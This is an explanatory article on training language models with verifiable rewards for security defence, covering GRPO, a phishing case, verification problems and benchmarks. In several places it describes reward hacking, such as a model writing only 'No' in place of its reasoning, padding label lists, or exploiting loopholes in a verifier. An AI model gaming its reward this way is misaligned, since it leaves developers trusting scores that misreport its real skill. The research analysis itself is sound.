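# Verifiable reinforcement-learning rewards for cybersecurity defence

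## What is a verifiable reward, and what do security analysts do?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check and score each attempt at a task, then making high-scoring behaviour more likely. It first became common in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the model's numerical answer with the known one or run its code. Cybersecurity defence is the work of noticing attacks on an organisation's computers, finding out what the attackers did and stopping them. RLVR can be applied to this work only where the work produces something a program can score.

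### Attempt, reward, update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers and adjust the parameters so that it imitates them. Reinforcement learning does not require example answers. The model attempts the task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of well-scored attempts more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook by Lambert, summarises the cycle as sampling several answers to several questions, taking a step towards the correct ones, and repeating, sometimes hundreds of times over the same questions.

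For chat assistants, the score came indirectly from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the standard method. People compared two outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred output the higher score. The reward model then scored new attempts during reinforcement learning. A learned preference score can cover almost anything people have opinions about, such as Lambert's example of an explanation of opportunity cost, which a reader would judge on clarity and completeness. But the score only estimates what people would prefer, and a model that trains against it for long enough can learn to produce text that scores well without being good. This is called reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025),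 the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives it as a reason for not using learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program, the verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is the broader term, because some tasks can be checked without a single stored answer. When a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the verifier can compare its answer with 77. A request for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers has endless correct answers, so the verifier runs the function on a few inputs and checks the outputs. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, defines the term just as broadly, including feedback from running code and formal validation. Security work needs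 this breadth because a verifier may have a record of what an intruder did, or it may only test whether the intruder still has access.

Mathematics and code came first because the checks were lying ready. For *DeepSeek-R1* the developers required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. They ran competition code against existing test cases, and added a second reward, of equal weight, for keeping to the required format. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training a model on a task depends on how well the task meets five conditions:

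- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, not only sorted into right and wrong.

A competition problem with an answer key meets the first four. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key. Much of the research on rewards for security defence consists of this kind of work.

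The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says the model must be able to practise by starting afresh, making many attempts and receiving an automatic reward for each. A mathematics problem starts afresh whenever someone asks it again, but a company's network does not reset this way after a break-in.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward of 1 carries little information if the model always earns 1 on that task. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the model usually does. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used algorithm, trains another network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the group's own average serves as the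 baseline. Each attempt receives an advantage:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the algorithm clips the incentive to change an attempt's probability by much in one update and applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

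Suppose the model must judge a security alert about an odd sign-in, and the right verdict is "attack". In eight attempts, it answers "attack" three times, earning 1 each time, and "harmless" five times, earning 0. The eight rewards have a mean of 3/8, or 0.375, and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because the formula gives rarer successes a larger advantage.

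If all eight attempts are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so software commonly adds a tiny constant to the divisor. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the alert. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale training, observes that such tasks take up places in each batch and make the remaining signal noisier. It proposes sampling more tasks than the batch needs and discarding those on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

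A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a security model from Cisco, used five, and a task-specific verifier gave each a reward of 0 or 1. If a model solves a certain kind of alert one time in ten, a group of five will contain no success about 59% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a group of 64. Partial credit also helps when every attempt fails, because wrong answers that uncovered different amounts of evidence can still earn different scores.

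The alert example uses an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer. GRPO then gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so when a muddled investigation ends in a lucky guess, training reinforces the muddled steps as well as the guess. A process reward scores intermediate steps. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, each step gets its own reward, the algorithm normalises these rewards across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose an investigation consists of a useful search, with a normalised reward of +1, followed by a useless one, with −1. The tokens in the useless search get an advantage of −1, while those in the useful search get 0 because their sum includes the later −1.

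### One phishing incident, from log to report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruits people to build training tasks for defenders' work. Its *Research Engineer* advertisement for the cybersecurity reinforcement-learning team describes a job that includes designing and implementing environments, which are settings where a model can act and receive a score. The aims listed include secure coding and repairing vulnerabilities. A later advertisement, *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), adds incident response and security analysis.

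Those last two are the daily work of a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. It defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks security rules. Security teams also use "incident" to mean the case file that groups the alerts and events belonging to one suspected attack.

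As an example of security analysts' work, suppose a manufacturer employs 3,000 people. One Tuesday morning, 300 of them receive an email that seems to come from the payroll department, with a link to a copy of the company's sign-in page. Ten people type in their passwords, including a clerk who pays suppliers.

**Telemetry.** The company's systems record all of this but don't identify it as an attack. The mail server logs the delivery at 8:51. A web filter logs the clerk's visit to the false page at 9:04. At 9:17 the sign-in service logs a successful login to the clerk's account from a country where the clerk has never worked, and at 9:21 the mailbox log shows a new rule that moves every message containing "invoice" to a folder nobody opens. Most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a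 handbook from the American not-for-profit MITRE. The analysts' output at this stage is a choice of which records to collect.

**Alert.** The human work in this step was done months earlier, when an analyst wrote a detection rule that compares each login with the user's history. The 9:17 login matches the rule, so the software raises an alert, an automatic notice that some recorded activity may be an attack.

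At 9:40 an analyst opens the alert for **triage**, which means deciding whether the threat is real and whether someone needs to look further. The clerk might be on holiday or using a service that routes traffic through another country. But the clerk's calendar shows a meeting at head office, and the building's door log confirms the clerk is there. The analyst records a verdict of "real", a priority, and a sentence or two of reasons, then passes the case on.

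**Investigation.** A second analyst starts from the login and searches backwards in time, finding the email and its other 299 recipients. The web filter shows which of them visited the false page, and the sign-in log shows unfamiliar logins to ten accounts. The analyst then searches forwards and finds the mailbox rule and a message, sent from the clerk's account at 9:33, that asks a colleague to change a supplier's bank details. The NIST guide gives taking over accounts by phishing and then using them for fraud as an example of an incident. The analyst now has a timeline, a list of affected accounts and an explanation of how the attacker got in, with log entries to support each part.

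**Containment.** The team resets the ten passwords and ends all open sessions, since a new password alone may leave the attacker signed in. It deletes the mailbox rule, blocks the fake page, removes the email from 300 mailboxes and calls the colleague to stop the payment. Containment produces a sequence of actions and a resulting state of the network. Locking all 3,000 accounts would also have shut out the attacker, but it would have locked out every legitimate user too. MITRE advises teams to take the organisation's mission into account when they respond.

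**Report.** Finally, someone writes up the incident. The next shift needs to know what is still unresolved, managers need a summary of the risk, and other organisations may want the address of the false page. The report is prose containing claims about what happened, the evidence for them and advice on what to change.

These products need different verifiers. A program can compare a verdict with a stored label and a list of accounts with a stored list. It has to examine the network afterwards to score containment. A written report usually needs a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for a grader to apply. Each comparison also depends on someone knowing the right answer, which is often uncertain in defensive work.

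### False alarms and missed attacks

A single number can be misleading even for plain verdicts. The login rule raises 200 alerts during the week of the phishing email. Ten come from the ten stolen accounts, and the other 190 from travelling staff and similar harmless causes. Suppose a model triages all 200 and marks 12 as attacks, eight of them correctly.

The four harmless logins that the model marked as attacks are false positives, and the two stolen accounts that it dismissed are false negatives. Precision is the share of marked alerts that were real attacks, here 8/12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the model marked, here 8/10, or 80%. The false positives lock four travellers out of their email for an hour or so, while the false negatives let the attacker keep two accounts.

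It is easy to raise either precision or recall if the other is allowed to fall. Marking all 200 alerts as attacks gives 100% recall but only 5% precision. Marking only the most blatant login, if it is an attack, gives 100% precision but only 10% recall. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when a model misses every attack. A model that dismisses every alert without reading it scores 95%, close to the 97% of the model above.

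GRPO does not correct a model that always answers "harmless". Suppose each correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and the model makes eight attempts at each of the 200 alerts. All eight attempts earn 1 on every harmless alert and 0 on every real attack. Because the rewards within each group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change, so its average reward stays at 0.95. A heavier penalty for missed attacks wouldn't help, because all eight attempts would receive it. The model has to flag a real attack at least occasionally before the reward can strengthen that behaviour.

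## Why is defensive security work hard to check?

The phishing example included an answer key showing which ten of the 200 login alerts were real attacks, so anyone could score a model's verdicts. A working security team seldom has such a key, and for some of its tasks nobody could write one.

### Missing records and planted evidence

Only the attacker knows everything the attacker did, so defenders have to reconstruct it from telemetry, often weeks later. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied forensic reports on 227 successful attacks, written over 20 years by the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. The reports identify the method of entry for 78% of the attacks but the start time for only 54%. The team spent 53 days on average investigating the 28 attacks with usable dates,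 so it had not rushed. If a model were rewarded for identifying when each attack began, nearly half of these attacks would have no recorded answer to check against.

Some attacks set off no alert, so a reward for judging alerts cannot count them when they are missed. In November 2021, an intruder entered one of the centre's database servers at 03:42, and the first alert came two minutes later, when the intruder used the server to scan other machines. Yang and colleagues point out that an intruder who stayed quiet after getting in could have been hard to detect. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert, and the team learned of them from users or other sources. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who stay on devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack standard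 telemetry. It also reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14.

Attackers also produce some of the evidence. In the phishing incident, the attacker chose the sender's name, the wording of the email and the country of the login. A login from the clerk's own city might not have raised an alert. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), both criminals and spies use legitimate tools and functions already built into their victims' systems to make detection less likely. A verifier that rewards a model for agreeing with the logs also rewards conclusions based on whatever the attacker put there.

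An empty search result can mislead in the same way. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising a language model's investigation of an alert. The model had to search replayed company logs for evidence and then dismiss the alert or pass it to a person. When the searches for surrounding activity found nothing, often because the model had looked in the wrong place, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from attacks.

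### Attack or authorised work?

Even a complete log may not show whether anyone did anything wrong. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The interviews showed that some of these "false positives" were mistakes by a detection tool, but more were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the activity matched the rule exactly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

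Yang and colleagues later quantified the distinction. They worked with two of the centre's analysts to sort the 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

A reward with only two labels, "attack" and "harmless", has no obvious place for a failed attempt, which is malicious but which the security team can usually ignore. Other events have no label at all, and they may include successful attacks that nobody noticed.

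Sorting the benign triggers took a lot of manual work because the traffic often did not show what had caused them. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences accounted for 2.7 million alerts. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. A verifier can mark such an alert correctly only if someone has given it information about the scanner.

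Staged data can accidentally remove this difficulty. In the sample of 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated all alerts from those two rules and no others would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The five approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2%, and the researchers' redesigned system missed 3.1%. The test does expose poor investigation, but a model trained on such data could earn nearly the maximum reward by learning two rule numbers.

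### Several good investigations and reports

The analyst in the phishing incident started from the strange login and worked back to the email. Another might have started with the mailbox rule, or with a phone call from the colleague who had been asked to change the bank details. All three routes lead to the same ten accounts, but a verifier that compared each step with one analyst's recorded route would penalise the other two. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) summarises interviews by Botta and colleagues with 14 security professionals, which identified the main skills as pattern recognition, inference and "bricolage", the ability to build a story from diverse pieces.

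Checking only the verdict avoids that problem but reveals little about the reasoning. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from their own systems. The analysts gave the right verdict 60 times out of 72, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60 verdicts. On a case of harmless traffic from software developers, 11 analysts gave the right verdict but only one could explain why it was right. The analysts had only about five minutes per case and all worked for the same SOC, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

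The researchers had trouble with the answers too. Three people graded the explanations and at first agreed on 82% of their codes. One case involved routine Windows connection checks from a machine that distributes network traffic. The paper's case summary lists it as a false positive, but a footnote calls it "a true alarm" because that machine should never have produced such traffic.

Written reports vary still more. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners and found that most of their organisations had no formal document stating what makes a report good. The interviewees wanted a clear conclusion, prioritised next steps and evidence that a third party could follow, but also detail and terminology suited to the reader. Two good reports on the phishing incident, one for managers and one for the next shift, could therefore have few sentences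 in common. The researchers turned these preferences into a checklist, which two experienced raters applied separately to ten real reports. The raters agreed on whether a report met the checklist's requirements for only a little over 60% of the items.

### Harm that never happens

After the team resets the ten passwords, no more money goes missing. The reset may have stopped the attacker, or the attacker may have already given up. The logs may look the same in both cases, so a reward for "no further loss" would go to an effective response and a pointless one alike.

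Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that a system is secure. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but a system with no break-ins may just not have been broken into yet. For example, Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which did not prove that the password was safe or that a longer one was necessary.

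Defenders can set observable goals, such as "no stolen session remains open", and use a program to test whether they have been met. But an attacker may succeed by a route that the goals don't cover. Herley adds that a new attack can show that a defence was missing, but no event can show that an existing defence was unnecessary. A containment reward that counts only the attacker's access could have the same bias towards too much defence, since locking every account would satisfy it.

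### One attack in a thousand alerts

Dismissing all 200 login alerts was 95% accurate, and that score rises as attacks get rarer. If 1 alert in 1,000 is an attack, a model that labels every alert benign is right 99.9% of the time but detects no attacks.

A capable model can look much worse. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, reports on one that recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. For comparison, it puts experienced analysts working under time pressure at 85–90% and 70–80%. The test contained 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent therefore escalated 461 attacks and 85 harmless alerts, a precision of 84%. How precision changes with the share of attacks follows from a short formula:

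**precision = (recall × attack share) / (recall × attack share + false-alarm rate × harmless share)**

The false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless alerts that the agent escalates, which is 26.6% here. If the same rates held for 100,000 alerts with 1 attack in every 1,000, the agent would find 97 of the 100 attacks but also escalate about 26,600 harmless alerts. Its precision would fall to 0.36%, or one real attack for every 275 escalations. Its accuracy would be about 73%, far below that of the model that finds nothing. For half of its escalations to be real attacks, it could escalate only about one harmless alert in 1,000.

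The share of alerts that are real attacks depends on what a team counts as an alert and as an attack. At the supercomputing centre it was about 1 in 13,000. One respondent to the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues put it at 1 in 100, and another at 50 in 200. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) used 74,909 alerts from a large telecommunications company, half of which analysts had marked as threats. Precision measured in one of these settings is a poor guide to precision in the others.

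The rarity of attacks also slows training. At 1 attack in 1,000, a batch of 128 randomly chosen alerts contains no attack 88% of the time. Developers can add more attacks to the training set, but the model may then learn to expect them too often. Some evidence from people suggests that training with a higher share of attacks helps. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which threats made up 52% of the training alarms for one group and 12% for another. The first group then caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. But 32% of the alarms in the final test were threats, so the result may not carry over to a stream where almost none are.

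### What each mistake costs

A false alarm usually costs some of an analyst's time. A missed attack can cost far more, because an alert that triage has closed may receive no further review. A team that wants to keep its expected losses low should therefore escalate an alert when the chance of an attack is greater than:

**cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)**

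Suppose a missed attack costs an office firm €50,000 and a false alarm costs €50 of an analyst's time. The firm should act on an alert if the probability of an attack is above 50/50,050, or about 0.1%. A factory faces the same potential loss, but it responds to an alarm by stopping a production line, which costs €10,000. Its threshold is 10,000/60,000, or about 17%. If an alert has a 1% chance of being an attack, the firm should act on it but the factory should not. The two organisations could therefore need different rewards even if they agreed on every fact.

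Researchers have to put numbers on this preference. *SIR-Bench* uses a combined score, F3, that treats recall as three times as important as precision. Ghifiardi and Rachman cap the share of escalated alerts that may be harmless, at 10% in the strict setting and at 30% and 50% in looser ones. Their reward weights threat coverage at 0.6, speed at 0.2 and false positives at 0.2, but another company could reasonably choose quite different weights.

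Analysts also disagree about how serious a problem false positives are. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts. Their interviewees did not regard false positives as a serious problem, yet 14 of the 20 practitioners in the later Oxford survey said their tools frequently produced them. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the confusion between tool errors and benign triggers partly explains the contradiction.

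Analysts' decisions can also reflect their employer's incentives. Some of the interviewees worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks, where a missed attack can bring a fine or make the firm look incompetent. An engineer at one such firm said that most of its analysts "are afraid not to raise [alerts] to the customer". A model trained on those analysts' decisions would also learn to raise alerts in a way that partly reflects the firm's own risk.

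### Does training favour offence?

Many offensive tasks end in a state that software can confirm, such as a crashed program or access to a protected file. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to gain full administrator control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. Each attempt starts on a fresh copy of the system, which contains a random secret that only an administrator can read. The model earns +1 if the check on the secret succeeds and −1 otherwise. Successful attempts can also earn an efficiency bonus.

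Few of the obstacles to checking defensive work arise here. The researchers planted the weakness themselves, so they know it exists. Any route to the secret counts, and success is visible. On 12 scenarios kept out of training, the model's success rate rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after it had imitated a stronger model, and then to 93.3% after reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that verifiable rewards can improve an offensive skill with few resources. The contrast with defence also predates language models. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) observes that attack exercises generally give more concrete measures of security, whereas most evaluations of intrusion detection need representative data with labelled attacks. Herley's asymmetry suggests that better tools will not remove the difference entirely, since a defender's success, unlike an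 attacker's, is often the absence of an event.

Attackers may not gain more overall, because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Normann and colleagues cite Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which went from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, with language-model agents finding most of the flaws. Repairing flaws helps defenders before a break-in, but it does little to help an analyst decide whether an intruder is already inside.

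Real intruders also have aims that are hard to check. They need to stay unnoticed and work out which data is worth stealing. The Linux reward measures neither, and no defender was watching those machines. Defenders have their own advantage in training, because they can stage an attack on a copy of their network and record it in full, while an outsider rarely has an accurate copy to practise on.

None of these studies trained the same model with similar effort on both offensive and defensive work, so they cannot show which side gains more. They do support the narrower conclusion that a reward for breaking into a prepared machine takes less work to produce and is more certain than one for judging an ambiguous alert. Developers who choose training tasks by how easily a program can score them will therefore tend to choose offensive ones, unless someone pays for the extra work of making defensive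 tasks checkable.

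## Which defensive tasks can a program already grade?

Defenders already maintain public catalogues of vulnerabilities and attack techniques so that different organisations can refer to the same thing by the same number, and a program can compare a model's answer with a catalogue entry. Other tasks produce something that runs, such as a detection rule or a repaired program, so a verifier can run it and observe the result.

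### Answers from public catalogues

Each publicly known vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, has an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the underlying mistakes. CWE-89, for example, covers database commands inserted through user input. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10 using eight properties, including whether the attacker needs an account. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue numbers the techniques that intruders use, such as T1566 for phishing and T1566.002 for the sub-technique of phishing with a link. ATT&CK also lists tactics, which are the intruders' goals, and mitigations against the techniques.

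*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) turns these catalogues and several public collections of detection rules into 16 training tasks with 32,000 items. Three tasks supply about 70% of the items: naming the technique in a described attack, listing mitigations for it, and finding the weakness class of a vulnerability. In others, the model identifies which technique a detection rule is meant to catch, how severe a vulnerability is, or which known hacking group behaves in the way described. The model puts its final answer in a box, as in *DeepSeek-R1*'s mathematics training.

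| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| One attack pattern | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 |
| One ATT&CK technique | 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for the right technique but the wrong sub-technique |
| A set of tactics, mitigations or weaknesses | F1, a measure of overlap with the correct set |
| Severity | 1 minus a tenth of the error in the CVSS score |
| A hacking group | 1 if any name in the answer is correct |

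The grader gives a half mark because some sources label only the general technique. A model that answers 7.5 for a vulnerability rated 9.8 still gets a severity reward of 0.77, which is generous. The severity reward also compares only the final scores, and CVSS weights data exposure and data alteration equally, so a model that confuses the two can get full marks.

### Partial credit for a list of labels

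Suppose the correct labels for the phishing incident are phishing (T1566), use of valid accounts (T1078), hiding artefacts (T1564) for the mailbox rule, and internal spearphishing (T1534) for the message to the colleague. A model returns the first two and wrongly adds brute force (T1110), which means guessing passwords.

Two of its three labels are right, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. It found two of the four correct labels, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. F1 combines the two:

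**F1 = 2 × labels in common / (labels given + labels in the correct set)**

Here that is 4/7, or 0.57. An all-or-nothing reward would give this answer 0, the same as an answer with nothing right.

F1 penalizes long lists. If the model listed 40 techniques, including all four correct ones, recall would be 100% but precision only 10%, and the reward would fall to 8/44, or 0.18. But adding one more label still raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. For the answer above, that threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. A model trained on F1 can therefore learn to include labels that are more likely wrong than right, which takes up an analyst's time if each one starts a search.

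The hacking-group reward has no such safeguard. Its verifier splits the answer at commas and gives full credit if any name matches, so a model could earn a reward of 1 by listing every group in ATT&CK. Only 779 of the 32,000 items come from this task, which limits how much the loophole could affect overall training.

### Rewards compared with supervised training

Alam and colleagues trained four small open models with GRPO, using eight attempts per question. The catalogues are long (CWE had 944 entries in January 2026), so all eight attempts at a question about a rare label often earned no reward. When no attempt earns full marks, their method, MinervaRL, shows the model the correct answer, usually with its catalogue entry, and asks for a short line of reasoning that leads to that answer. Filters discard reasoning that mentions the supplied answer, repeats itself or is rated as poor by a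 small classifier. Every ten training steps, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the remaining reasoning from the original question alone. None of the filters tests whether the reasoning is true, so a plausible but false justification can pass.

GRPO raised the average score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tests from 48.6 to 56.0, and MinervaRL raised it from 48.6 to 60.2. Most of MinervaRL's gain came from the four tests that resemble the training tasks, where the average rose from 37.1 to 61.7. On the other eight, it rose from 54.4 to 59.5.

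The researchers also fine-tuned the model to give correct answers without reasoning. On validation questions from Minerva's own tasks, this supervised model beat GRPO by 58.6 to 50.3. On AthenaBench-Mini, a separate test, it scored 38.7, down from 43.0 before any training, while GRPO scored 57.4 and MinervaRL 63.3. This suggests that imitating bare answers taught the model habits that helped only on the training tasks. The researchers used both sets of questions to choose which version of the reward-trained model to keep, which probably raised its scores a little.

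Models that answered more questions correctly did not necessarily give more useful answers. Alam and colleagues took 752 questions that five Llama-based models had all answered correctly and asked GPT-5.2 which responses an analyst would prefer. GPT-5.2 chose the original Llama model's responses most often and those of the model trained with GRPO alone least often.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning offers a comparison with a stronger supervised model. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about two million examples with written-out reasoning, then trained it with rewards using GRPO. Security questions made up 40% of the GRPO data, and the rest covered mathematics and following instructions.

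| Test | Questions | After supervised stage | After reward stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness class of a vulnerability | 1,000 | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| The same, for recent vulnerabilities | 3,000 | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Attack techniques in a text | 60 | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| Severity of a vulnerability | 1,000 | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Multi-step questions about threats | 200 | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| General security knowledge | 100 | 80.6% | 78.2% |

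The reward stage clearly helped with classification. On the first test, this 8-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5 (72.8%). The gain on attack techniques was measured on only 60 questions, and the two losses are small enough to be chance. The reward stage followed supervised training, so the figures do not show how much the same amount of further supervised training would have achieved.

At first, the verifier checked only the final answer, so the model learned to skip the reasoning. It could write only "No" in place of its reasoning and still receive the reward for a correct answer. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for missing, very short or repetitive reasoning. This ensures that some reasoning appears but does not test whether it is sound.

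### Running a detection rule

In the phishing incident, a rule written months earlier raised the first alert. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write such rules. The Microsoft researchers chose 37 public threat reports and detection references, carried out the attacks on real machines in an isolated part of the company's cloud, and collected the logs. Each set of logs covers one to three days and includes harmless background activity. In each of 50 tasks, a model receives a description of the behaviour to detect. It can search the reports, inspect the logs and try out queries before submitting a working query and a rule in Sigma, a format that many security products can import.

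The quality of these two products determines 65% of the score. The verifier runs over the rows that the query returned and calculates F1, while a model judge grades the Sigma rule. The other 35% goes to earlier steps:

- choosing a relevant report, as graded by the model judge (12.5%);
- searching the right log tables (10%);
- naming the right ATT&CK techniques (7.5%);
- running at least two successful queries (5%).

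For techniques and tables, the verifier divides the number of labels the two lists share by the number of distinct labels across both. The phishing answer above would score 2/5, or 0.4, on this measure.

The answer key for the query is a set of text patterns. For the theft of clipboard contents, a row counts as correct if the program is one of three clipboard tools and a command shell started it. An administrator's harmless use of the same tool would also count. The score therefore measures agreement with the researchers' patterns, which may not exactly match what the simulated attacker did.

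In one published attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a query to find commands passed to `at`, a Linux program that schedules tasks. The model earned nearly all the marks for the earlier steps, but its query reached an F1 of only 0.35. Precision was low, probably because the query's last condition matched every use of `at`, even when no other command had fed into it. The researchers report an overall score of 0.552, although the parts they list add up to 0.602.

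Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average of the 16 model configurations in the paper, at 0.637. A later version of Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* announcement adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reports a top score of 0.685. The 16 configurations averaged 0.585 on attacks on single Linux machines but only 0.282 on attacks on cloud accounts, where the evidence is spread over several logs. Chakraborty and colleagues propose using the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, but they did not train a model on them. The short logs are also a poor guide to how many false alarms a rule would raise over months in a large company.

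### Testing a patch twice

A patch, a change to a program's code that repairs a vulnerability, needs two tests. The known exploit must stop working, and the program must still work as intended. Without the second test, a model could earn the reward by deleting the vulnerable feature.

The US defence research agency DARPA used both tests in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source software containing 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them planted. An input that triggered a vulnerability, usually by crashing the program, earned up to two points, and a successful patch earned up to six. The organisers tested each patch against all seven teams' exploits, so a patch that blocked only its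 own team's exploit could fail.

Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. Only 31.7% of the patches from one team, Theori, were correct, and its penalties dropped it from second place to third. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition before reaching a final verdict, because a patch can block the exploit and pass the functional tests without being correct.

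A patch can stop a known attack without fully fixing the vulnerability, as happened with a Java library called plexus-utils. The library unpacks archives, and an attacker could name a file in the archive so that it was written outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. This stopped the known attack, but files could still escape into a neighbouring folder whose path began with the same characters, such as "target_EVIL" next to "target". The developers closed that gap in 2025.

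*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and tests a way to find such gaps automatically. One agent repaired a known vulnerability, and another then attacked the repaired program. Across 101 vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. Each new exploit became a test that later patches had to pass. The resulting patches blocked 84.7% of exploits that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt at repair. A reward built this way gets stricter as the attacker improves, but a failed search for exploits does not prove that none exists.

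The verifier also has to detect when a test has not really run. Every exploit will fail against a program that no longer builds, so Iranmanesh and colleagues record such cases as inconclusive. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes another safeguard, which requires the exploit to work before the patch, fail after it, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in that study passed, but according to the paper, this does not measure whether the patches are correct in general.

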